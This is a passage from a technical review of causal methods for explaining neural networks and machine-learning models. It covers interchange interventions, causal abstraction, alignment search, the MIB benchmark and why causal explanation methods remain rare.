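The second sentence determines what the experiment measures. If it contains a random name in place of Mary, the experiment identifies components that make the network predict Mary rather than a random name, and these may differ from the components that distinguish the giver from the receiver.

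### A network that adds three numbers

An example from Geiger, Lu and colleagues shows how an interchange intervention tests a hypothesis. A network takes three digits a, b and c and returns their sum. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b at some location L and then adds c.

1. Run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3). It returns 6.
2. Run it on the source input (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L. If the hypothesis is right, they represent 4 + 5 = 9.
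3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite L with the recorded activations.
4. Make the same change in the hypothesised algorithm. Setting S to 9 and leaving c at 3 gives 9 + 3 = 12.

The network passes if it also returns 12. If it still returns 6, L has no influence on this answer. If it returns 15, the sum of the source input, L probably encodes all three of that input's numbers.

However, passing one test is weak evidence. The swap would also give 12 if L held b + c (1 + 11) or a + c (10 + 2). The source input (5, 5, 5) separates the three hypotheses, because it gives 13 for a + b, 11 for b + c and 12 for a + c. Geiger, Lu and colleagues require a match for every pair of inputs, which means a million pairs for three digits from 0 to 9.

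Even a million matches would not show that L holds the sum a + b. L might instead hold a and b as separate numbers that a later layer adds. Swapping L would still replace a + b in the final sum, so the network would pass every test.

An interchange intervention still gives much better evidence than a probe, which is a simple model trained to read a quantity from the activations. If the rest of the network ignored L, a probe might recover a + b from L anyway, but the swap would leave the output at 6.

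Geiger, Lu and colleagues also applied the method to trained language models. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were full of negations and words like "every" and "some". BERT got 88 per cent right, and its activations partly matched a logical algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An older type of network got 46 per cent right, and its activations did not match the algorithm.

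### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one that correctly predicts the results of interventions on it. Here the detailed model N is the network and the simpler model H is the hypothesised algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues start with an alignment, which assigns each variable in H its own group of activations and says how to translate the activations into a value of that variable. The alignment may leave some activations out. H is a causal abstraction of N under the alignment if

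τ(N after intervention i) = H after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Here τ translates the state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention. In the addition example, i overwrites L with its activations for (4, 5, 6), and ω(i) sets S to 9.

A trained network rarely satisfies this exactly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If each base input is also its own source, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

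Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate the exact relation with a network whose weights they set by hand. It receives two pairs of shapes and returns "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With three shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. The network and the algorithm agreed for all 81³ (about 531,000) ways to choose a base input and a separate source input for each of the two checks.

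In trained networks, a single neuron seldom corresponds to a single variable. Suppose two neurons store two yes-or-no values, x1 and x2, in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. Their activations are (0.94, −0.34) when only x1 is 1, and (1.28, 0.60) when both are 1, so changing x2 alone requires changing both neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps values there and rotates back. It learns the rotation that gives the highest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the hypothesised algorithm.

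### Many explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough to search the possible explanations systematically. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

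They tried the two main strategies in the field. One first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the right outputs by itself, then interprets its neurons as logical steps. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, and these had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each. The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the activations. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100 per cent, some for each algorithm.

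The totals probably overstate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ only by one unimportant connection. But two different algorithms got perfect scores in the same network, and that result doesn't depend on how anyone counts circuits.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

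To test whether these results were peculiar to toy networks, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers and could not search the earlier ones. Nobody has done a comparable count for a large language model, so the scale of the problem there is unknown.

They also discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network may likewise accept any explanation that works. But someone who wants to know whether a network will behave well on new kinds of input has reason to care which explanation is right, because explanations that agree on the tested inputs can disagree on others.

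In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, while translating a network's internal activity into text was proving tractable.

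### How complex may the alignment be?

DAS allows only rotations, which are linear. The definition of causal abstraction has no such limit, and some networks appear to store information in non-linear ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the alignment, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, for interventions that use values from real inputs. The theorem makes five assumptions:

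- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If the activations identify the input, a complex enough alignment can calculate from them what the algorithm would do. It can then set new activations that make the network return the algorithm's answer, so the alignment itself runs the algorithm, whatever the network was doing.

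Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such alignments can be learned in practice. They compared rotations with flexible alignments that were themselves neural networks, and measured IIA on inputs not used to train the alignments. On the task with two pairs, now using lists of numbers instead of shapes, rotations matched the algorithm well in the early layers of a small trained network but much less well in the third, which might suggest that the network computes the two comparisons early on. With flexible alignments, the difference between layers disappeared. Flexible alignments even reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50 per cent.

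The second task used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet flexible alignments reached 100 per cent IIA in untrained models of every size. Rotations came close to a perfect score in the largest model only once it was fully trained.

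The theorem guarantees that an alignment exists, but learning one can fail. In the first task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first item and works out the rest in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50 per cent even with flexible alignments, probably because those alignments were still too simple.

Restricting alignments to rotations makes a test informative, since an untrained network can fail it. But a researcher who uses only rotations assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. If it doesn't, the test will miss a variable that the network uses. If the researcher allows more complex alignments, a high score may come from the alignment rather than the network. No one has found a principled way to decide how complex an alignment to allow.

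### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs. Some points in the brain matched by chance because the analysis compared so many without correcting for the number of comparisons.

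The paper runs a similar test on a version of BERT with random weights. It feeds 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and compares the activations in each layer with whether the review was positive or negative. Several patterns of activity were correlated with sentiment at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. A random network can't have learned anything about sentiment, but its activations still depend on the input words, and words like "awful" indicate sentiment by themselves.

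The paper acknowledges that the standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations. The probe is more worrying, because its result can be well above chance and still no better than the result for a random network. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same design but random weights, as a baseline. Researchers can also randomise only some layers or use a partly trained copy, depending on which alternative explanation they want to rule out. For probes, the comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects considerably smaller.

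A random baseline would have exposed the flexible alignments that scored 100 per cent on untrained Pythia models. It would not help to choose among the explanations of the XOR network, because they all describe a trained network that does compute XOR. The paper acknowledges this and calls correcting the false positives that a random baseline catches a low bar. It suggests more targeted interventions when several pathways are each sufficient for a behaviour.

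### Saying what a claim covers

To address these problems, Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state three things with every claim about a network's internals. The addition example can illustrate each one.

- The target quantity, or estimand, is what the experiment is meant to measure. Here it is the network's output after someone replaces the activations at L.
- The class of interventions is the set of changes that the claim covers. Here these are swaps with activations from other triples of digits, so the claim doesn't extend to noise or to larger numbers.
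- The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. After the single swap with (4, 5, 6), it includes a + b, b + c and a + c. After all million swaps, it still includes a network that stores a and b separately at L and adds them later.

Joshi and colleagues argue that many published claims go further than this. Researchers who find that ablating a circuit changes a behaviour often call the circuit the key mechanism for it, although they have tried only one kind of ablation on certain prompts. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often treat these features as the network's own concepts, but training only makes them good at reconstructing the activations, and another set might do this equally well.

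More data may not shrink the equivalence class. If sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's texts, no analysis of those texts can separate a feature for sentiment from a feature for topic. The researcher needs texts in which only the sentiment or only the topic changes.

The proposal is sound, but the third requirement is hard to meet in full. Méloux, Portet and colleagues could list the rival explanations because their networks had only a few neurons. For a large language model, researchers can list only the rivals that someone has thought of, and the equivalence class may be much larger.

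### MIB: comparing methods on language models

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on four language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. One part of it scores circuits. Everything outside the circuit gets activations from a second input that calls for a different answer, and the score is

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole network) − m(nothing)]

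where m is the strength of the network's preference for the original answer over the other one. "Nothing" means that every component has been patched. If m is 4 for the whole network, −4 for nothing and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. Mueller and colleagues calculate this for circuits of many sizes and report the average distance from 1, so a lower number is better.

A low distance means that the circuit behaves like the network, but many different circuits might do so. MIB therefore includes a network that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a known circuit. On this network, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

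The table shows both scores for the task with Mary and John. Exact patching tests one connection at a time. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. The two versions shown average the gradients over several steps between the two inputs. Information flow routes is a non-causal method based on similarities between what one component writes and what the next one reads.

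| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 Small and the worst on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together. Information flow routes did as well on the known circuit as one version of attribution patching, although its circuits reproduced real models' behaviour poorly. With only one known circuit, it is hard to say how general these reversals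 are, but they show that a circuit's faithfulness is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

In the other part of MIB, the task is to find the variables of a hypothesised algorithm, and the results are scored by IIA. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then reads off the letter there. For addition, it carries the one. If the base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47, the swap changes the carried digit from 1 to 0, so the answer should change from 42 to 32. The table gives the percentage of correct results in the best layer.

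| Method | Answer position, Gemma 2 | Answer position, Llama 3.1 | Carried digit, Gemma 2 | Carried digit, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 93 | 91 | 35 | 65 |
| Selected neurons | 84 | 73 | 43 | 58 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 65 | 65 | 44 | 55 |
| All activations at one position | 77 | 68 | 35 | 45 |

DAS found the answer position most reliably. It has an advantage over sparse autoencoders because it fits its features to the hypothesised algorithm, while they learn theirs without using it. But the autoencoder features also did no better than ordinary neurons on most tasks.

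No method clearly found the carried digit, and the results for Gemma 2 were no better than chance. The models may not carry the one at all, or they may store the digit in a non-linear way. Mueller and colleagues hope that more complex feature spaces will do better. But given Sutter and colleagues' results, a higher score from a more complex method would be convincing only if the same method failed on an untrained network.

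*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB that attracted four teams and ten methods. One team improved the scores for finding variables, partly by using non-linear projections of the activations. The other three worked on circuits, where it helped to average the rankings from several methods and to discard connections whose effect changed sign from one sample of examples to another. The circuits came closer to the models' behaviour, but the published results include no score on the known circuit for any of the new methods, so it is unclear whether the methods got better at finding the right circuit.

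### Simulated systems with known explanations

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, July 2026) is a much broader test of the measures themselves. It contains ten simulated systems for which scientists agree on a simpler explanation. One simulates the particles of a gas, which the gas laws describe at a higher level. Others simulate predators and prey, an electronic circuit, and a language-model-style network compiled from a short program. Each system also has deliberately broken explanations, which a good measure should distinguish from the correct one.

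Of more than thirty measures tried, those based on causal abstraction did best overall. Measures that only compared outputs, or checked what information a system contained, often failed to reject wrong explanations or gave correct ones poor scores.

Six further experiments used small models with a hidden fault, such as an influence from a variable that the explanation leaves out. IIA detected only two of the six faults. It compares final outputs, so it can miss errors in the intermediate steps, and it doesn't test the parts of the system that the explanation ignores.

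Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues propose a new measure, Causal Abstraction Error, which detected all six faults. It is the average of

D(what the explanation predicts, what the system does)

over many random interventions, where D measures the difference after translating the system's state into the terms of the explanation. Some interventions change several variables at once. Others put noise into the parts that the explanation leaves out, and if the output changes, the error goes up. Without the noise test, the measure missed two of the six faults.

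The noise test is stricter than the definition by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues. Their alignment for the hand-built network leaves out the second hidden layer, which passes the results of the two checks to the output. Noise in that layer could change the answer, so the test could penalise an explanation that is correct by their definition. The noise can also push a system into states it would never reach by itself. In one of the six experiments, this raised the error of the correct explanation and made the faulty one harder to detect.

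For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to separate correct explanations from broken ones. Rarer failures take more interventions to find. An explanation that is wrong for one input in a thousand takes thousands of interventions to expose, regardless of the network's size.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues proposed the new measure and also designed the faults it was tested on, so others need to confirm its perfect record. Only one of the ten systems is a neural network, and its weights came from a compiler instead of training. The researchers also supplied the correct alignment by hand for every system. With a trained network, someone has to search for the alignment, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure alone can't rule out an alignment made complex enough to pass.

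## Why few causal explanation methods have been built

Researchers have tried intervening on records, pixels, texts and activations, yet reviewers keep describing causal explanation methods as rare. In 2021, Chou and colleagues called the literature connecting causal relations to explainable AI "scarce". Whether this description is right depends on what counts as a causal method.

### Counting causal methods

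Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, surveyed the subject at a time when they knew of no other comprehensive review of it. They define a causal method as one that explains a decision by what the decision would have been in a different situation, such as with another input or another model component. Their summary table lists 25 works:

- eleven on counterfactual examples, a group that also includes the causal concept effect
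- seven on the effects of parts of a model or of the factors behind its inputs
- four on fairness
- three on using interpretability to guarantee or check causal claims

Few of these explanation methods use a causal model of the world. Wachter and colleagues, whose method belongs to the counterfactual group, deliberately left causal models out. Of the seven works on effects, five treat the network itself as the causal system, and only two start from a causal graph of the factors behind the data.

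The survey's boundary between causal and traditional methods is also hard to defend. Moraffah and colleagues class LIME as traditional and write that traditional methods cannot estimate how altering a feature would change a prediction. But they also describe LIME as altering the input and running the model on the result. Wu, Wang and colleagues found in *A Causality Inspired Framework for Model Interpretation* that the scores of some representative explanation methods correspond to average treatment effects, the usual measure of an intervention's average effect. If that correspondence is enough to make a method causal, some established methods are already causal.

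For *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) searched four databases and kept 51 peer-reviewed papers about causality and explanation. This count overstates the number of methods, because some of the papers only criticise explainable AI for ignoring causality, and three recommend explanations as a source of hypotheses for scientists to test. The rest use causal ideas to support explanation, and many of them propose methods.

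The same search undercounts experiments on neural networks. A paper matched only if its title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "causal", a word beginning with "expla", and "XAI" or one of the two phrases it stands for. Researchers who overwrite a network's activations usually call their work interpretability, so many of their papers would not have matched.

Anna Rodum Bjøru's doctoral thesis, *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI* (2026), includes a systematic review and draws a more useful distinction between internally causal methods, which measure the direct effect of a model's input features on its output, and externally causal methods, which measure the indirect effect of real-world concepts on the output. In the loan example, training affects the score only indirectly, through income.

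Externally causal methods are rare. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) discusses three earlier methods that explain a trained model through a causal model of concepts distinct from its input features. It also discusses LEWIS, which works on tables whose features are already concepts. This list is not exhaustive, and the causal versions of Shapley values and recourse would lengthen it if income and training count as concepts. But even a generous list would be much shorter than the 48 methods that Knab and colleagues found in the LIME family alone.

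Experiments on the inside of networks, by contrast, have become common. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. On average, 19 per cent were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, slightly more than were about feature attribution. From one meeting to the next, the share rose from 18 to 23 per cent at NeurIPS, from 8 to 17 at ICML, and from 20 to 30 at ICLR.

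There are more than a hundred of these papers from six meetings, though some only look for information in the activations and report no interventions. The claim that causal methods are few is therefore true of methods that use a causal model of the world, but experiments on networks are common.

### What limited each kind of method

*Does the Model Say What the Data Says?* (2025) gives three reasons why causal methods are hard to apply at scale: the causal graph is unknown, confounding is hard to handle, and the methods need a lot of computation. Questions about a concept or the inside of a network raise two more obstacles. It may be impossible to change one concept at a time, and several explanations may fit the evidence equally well.

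In the table, "main" marks the obstacle that did most to limit each kind of method, and "some" marks others that also limited it.

| Kind of method | Unknown causal graph | Unknown equations or noise for the individual | Concepts that can't be changed alone | Computing cost | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with causal sampling | Main | – | – | Some | Some |
| Causal Shapley values | Main | – | – | Some | Some |
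| Causal recourse | Some | Main | – | – | Some |
| Actual causes | Some | Some | – | Main | Some |
| Concept effects in texts | Some | Some | Main | Some | – |
| CEBaB and LIBERTy | – | – | Main | – | Some |
| Network internals | – | – | Some | Some | Main |

**Unknown graphs.** According to Bjøru and colleagues, an externally causal method needs three parts: the model being explained, a causal model of the concepts, and a mapping that turns concept values into inputs. For a face classifier, for instance, the mapping has to produce a photograph from values such as "young" and "smiling". A developer starts with only the model being explained and has to obtain the other two parts from data or expert knowledge.

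Algorithms that infer a graph from data often leave several candidates, as with the bank's records of training and income. Roos et al. (2026), in *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data*, work with all the graphs that fit the data.

In most of the tests, this approach came closer on average to the true causal Shapley values than marginal or conditional values did, even when the algorithm had inferred the wrong set. An unknown graph is therefore less of a problem for someone who wants reasonable values across many cases. But the approach doesn't help an applicant deciding whether to enrol on a course, because the answer depends on which graph is right.

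**Confounding.** Methods that explain a model's outputs by input pixels avoid most of these problems, but their explanations are less useful. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* describes causal approaches as increasingly popular, but criticises existing ones for explaining outputs by small units such as pixels, which give little guidance on how to change a model's behaviour. It also criticises their assumption that no unmeasured factor influences both the features and the model's predictions, because this assumption fails once the features are larger and more meaningful.

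Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients, and the machine leaves a mark in the corner of each image. A classifier relies on the mark and ignores the lungs. An experimenter could discover this by covering the corner, without knowing anything about the hospital. But fluid in the lungs is also more common among the sickest patients, so images that show fluid tend to have the mark and get a high risk score. Anyone who estimates the effect of fluid on the score from existing images will get the wrong answer unless they account for the severity of the illness, which the image files may not record.

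When individual equations in the causal model are unknown, one of the earlier methods that Bjøru and colleagues discuss estimates average effects instead of exact counterfactuals. Two others fit equations to data under assumptions such as linearity or additive noise. Bjøru's thesis presents a method for calculating approximate bounds on a counterfactual probability when the causal model is only partly known.

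The loan example shows that partial knowledge can give tight bounds for a group but useless ones for one of its members. If we know only the approval rate at each level of training, and training is unconfounded, we can infer that the bank would have approved between 15.8 and 15.9 per cent of the people it refused with three years of training if they had had four. But for the single applicant with an income of 8, equations that fit the data equally well give opposite answers about whether a fourth year would have led to approval, so the bounds are 0 and 100 per cent.

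**Computation.** In 2020 Moraffah and colleagues described one kind of ablation, removing a component and retraining the model, as requiring too much computation to be practical. Approximations such as attribution patching, ReX and Causal Integrated Gradients have since reduced the computation needed considerably, though they can go wrong. Computation now seems a weaker explanation for the shortage than the others, because more computing power can't establish causal facts such as whether training raises income.

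Researchers who experiment on networks have the graph, the equations and complete control, yet they have found many explanations that pass the same tests. Counterfactual explanations have the same problem, since many altered records can reverse the same decision. Moraffah and colleagues suggest reporting all of them or finding a way to choose the best. Reporting several altered records is reasonable, because each correctly describes how the model f behaves. Reporting several incompatible algorithms for a network is less satisfactory, because the network can't be computing them all.

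### Methods that nobody could check

Moraffah and colleagues thought causal explanations were even harder to evaluate than other explanations, because no ground truth existed for them. The usual datasets, which were records of German borrowers, American borrowers and criminal defendants, contained neither counterfactual outcomes nor the true effects of a model's components.

Researchers therefore checked instead whether a counterfactual example changed few features, stayed close to the original record, resembled the training data and took little time to find. If a method produced several examples, they also checked whether these differed from one another. None of these measures shows whether an explanation is causally correct. For example, the record (3, 10) would score just as well even if the refused applicant had no way to earn 10.

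This makes causal methods harder to justify, because adding a causal graph makes an explanation method slower and more demanding, and the standard measures may show no improvement. The diagnosis is now partly out of date, because CEBaB, LIBERTy and MIB supply reference effects for texts and networks. The problem remains for advice to people, since nobody can observe the same applicant both with and without another year of training.

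### What researchers publish and what people use

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability researchers have put new methods ahead of clear objectives. Of the 617 papers, 77 per cent proposed a new method as their main contribution, while only 11 per cent formally defined interpretability or explainability. Papers from two neighbouring fields showed a similar pattern. At CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, 77 per cent proposed a new method and none gave a formal definition. At ACL 2025, a language processing conference, the figures were 66 and 4 per cent.

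A causal method has to start with a definition of what someone changes, what they hold fixed and which output they compare. If a paper introduces scores without defining what they are supposed to measure, the scores can't be right or wrong, and readers can't tell whether the method is causal. If researchers publish tools without these definitions, the field will therefore have many methods but few that clearly count as causal.

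These percentages come from answers by a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88 per cent). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. None of the questions was about whether a method was causal, so the link between missing definitions and missing causal methods is an inference.

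They also surveyed people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. The main results cover 34 researchers and practitioners, who could give more than one answer to each question:

| Answer | Share of the 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% |
| Used counterfactual explanations | 26.5% |
| Used mechanistic interpretability | 11.8% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
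| Chose it because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 44.1% |

Causal methods are at a disadvantage if people choose explanation methods for convenience. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) says tools that explain a model after training dominate because they work on many kinds of model without changes to the model's internals. A method like causal Shapley values needs causal knowledge about each new dataset, which no software package can supply. If nearly half of users don't know how to check an explanation, greater accuracy is unlikely to persuade them to use a causal method.

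However, the sample is small. Forty-three people replied, and the main results exclude nine who had used only models that are interpretable by design, so each remaining person accounts for about 3 percentage points. About 71 per cent of the respondents worked in academia and only 18 per cent in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part. The survey didn't ask why anyone had avoided causal methods, so it shows that convenience matters to this group, but not that convenience led people to avoid those methods.

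### Do most users need a causal model of the world?

Perhaps causal methods are rare because most users don't need them. A developer debugging a model wants to know what the model does with its inputs, and experiments on the model can show that without any theory of how training affects income. A causal graph could even mislead the developer by crediting fields that the model never reads.

The survey gives this view some support. About 62 per cent of respondents produced explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, and 53 per cent wanted to debug or improve a model. Some philosophers would go further and drop causal vocabulary altogether. *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (Buijsman, 2026), for example, interprets explainable AI in non-causal terms.

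Carloni and colleagues report a related argument by Zednik and Boelsen, who contrast a bank's model with a scientific one. If a counterfactual explanation shows that a bank's model would have approved a client with twice the income, then doubling the income would change the decision, because the bank uses the model to decide. But if a model of diabetes predicts a lower risk for a patient who weighs less, losing weight may not reduce the patient's risk, because the model only approximates the biology. On this argument, the bank's client needs no causal model beyond the bank's model, while the scientist has to run further tests.

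The argument is right about the income field, but it may not hold for a client who raises their income. Suppose the client doubles their income by changing jobs, and the bank also considers how long applicants have been with their employer. The new job resets that figure to zero, so the bank may refuse the client again for following the explanation as advice, even though the explanation was correct about the model.

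Not all users want to debug models, either. In the same survey, 59 per cent wanted to understand patterns in data, slightly more than wanted to debug, and half produced explanations for experts in other fields. Some respondents may have been satisfied with associations. But a doctor who asks why a model links a symptom to a disease is usually asking about patients, and experiments on the model alone can't answer that question.

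Debugging a model sometimes requires knowledge of the world. Experiments on the pneumonia model would show how it responds to asthma, but only someone with medical knowledge would recognise that the response is dangerous. That knowledge does not have to be a complete set of equations.

It is also unclear how much users want causal explanations. Carloni and colleagues cite a pilot study by Taschdjian in which participants preferred causal explanations to other kinds when the explanations were charts, but liked them least when they were text. This suggests that a causal explanation may not appeal to users even when it is correct, though a pilot study is not conclusive.

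Low demand is therefore a good explanation of why developers have kept using LIME and SHAP, and in many of those cases they lose little by doing so. It explains much less about recourse, where the applicant needs to know what an action would do. Researchers have continued to work on that problem. For example, *Causal CSSE* (Krauss et al., 2025) adds causal relations between attributes to an existing counterfactual method to make its suggestions more realistic. But such methods lack reliable knowledge of those relations, and a bank can't get it by querying its own model.

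## What a sound evaluation would require

To test an explanation, researchers must first decide what would make it correct, and they disagree about whether a correct explanation exists. In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) wrote that explanations rarely have a ground truth, or correct answer to compare them with, because people want different things from them. The engineers of a self-driving car may want every detail, whereas its driver wants something short. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They found no agreed standard and count the lack of ground truth among the obstacles.

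### Karimi's two theorems

Karimi argues that the ground truth does exist, and that it is the causal model of the relevant system. The argument starts from six questions that people ask of explanations:

1. What explains the distribution of the data?
2. What underlying factors generate the data?
3. How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
4. How do the model's internal mechanisms work?
5. Why did the model make this decision?
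6. Why would the decision have been different for another input?

Karimi defines an answer to any of these questions as accurate and complete if it exactly matches the answer derived from the true structural causal model.

According to the sufficiency theorem, anyone with full access to M can answer all six questions if M has no causal loops, no unmeasured common causes and well-defined noise terms. This is because M determines the distribution of the data, the result of every intervention and every counterfactual, which can be computed by abduction, action and prediction.

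The necessity theorem concerns someone who has a different model M̂, with at least one wrong equation or a wrong distribution of the noise. M̂ will then give a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions. The proof assumes that the questions can tell models apart:

for any two different models M and M̂ in the class, some question Q has Q(M) ≠ Q(M̂)

Both theorems follow almost immediately from their premises. If the right answer is defined as the one M gives, then M is always right. If any two different models also give different answers to some question, then any model that differs from M gets at least one question wrong.

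Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares M to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor for a given problem. Researchers rarely have that classifier, but it defines the limit they are trying to approach. However, they can measure an ordinary classifier's error rate without it, by checking predictions on new cases. Similarly, they can check a claim about f by running f. They can't check a claim about what a particular applicant would have earned with more training, and making M the standard doesn't help them do so.

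The assumption in the necessity theorem can also fail, though harmlessly. Suppose the income equation is X2 = 2·X1 + 1 + N, where N is noise that is symmetric around zero. Replacing N with −N for everyone changes the equation but not the records, the experimental results or the counterfactuals, because the noise inferred for each person also changes sign. The questions therefore can't single out one true model.

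More importantly, the necessity theorem applies only to someone who wants to answer all six questions, so it doesn't show that each question requires M. A regulator who asks whether the bank's score uses the training field will get the same answer whether training raises income or income pays for training. Karimi argues that the third question requires causal knowledge because someone who only observes inputs and outputs might be misled by a hidden common cause. Someone who can query f avoids this problem by setting the inputs.

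Having the true causal model, M, isn't always enough in practice, either. Anyone with a copy of a neural network has M, and so has an accurate and complete answer to the fourth question in Karimi's sense. But people want a simpler account, and M doesn't determine which simplification is the correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues found that two different algorithms could fit the same small network perfectly. Karimi accepts that a perfect causal model of pixels would not help people until someone translated it into familiar concepts, and that no single choice of concepts is right for everyone.

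Still, Karimi is right that a causal question has a correct answer once someone has said what changes, what stays fixed and which output to compare. This removes much of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues, who divide an explanation's quality into how well it generalises, how faithful it is to the model and how well it persuades its users. Faithfulness to f has a ground truth, but persuasiveness depends on the user, so the engineer and the driver can prefer different explanations even if both are faithful.

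### What a test needs

**A stated question.** Suppose one method reports that an extra unit of training has an effect of 0 on the refused applicant's score and an extra unit of income has an effect of 1. Another method reports 2 and 1. The correct answers depend on the question:

| Question | Training | Income |
|---|---|---|
| What if someone edits this field in the record? | 0 | 1 |
| What if this changes in the applicant's life? | 2 | 1 |

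Each method answers one of the two questions exactly and gets the other wrong. If a benchmark's designers don't choose which question to test, either method could rank first.

The evaluator needs a **reference effect**, which is the true effect for the chosen question, obtained independently of the method under test. Sun and colleagues calculated their reference values in almost the same way as DAG-SHAP's own values, so DAG-SHAP was bound to do well. The evaluator can usually get the reference effect for questions about f by running f, but needs an experiment or a simulation for questions about people.

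Interventions should be realistic, meaning that the altered inputs resemble the cases the question is about. Slack and colleagues' classifier was biased on real records but not on the artificial ones LIME generates, so a test on those artificial records would have missed the bias. Unusual inputs are appropriate when the question is about them, such as when a bank wants to know how its model handles typing errors.

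**Controls.** Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignments scored up to 100 per cent on networks with random weights, so the same score on a trained network would not show that the explanation is right. A sound evaluation also needs simple baselines, because most of the established methods tested on CEBaB were no better than comparing f's outputs on two similar reviews.

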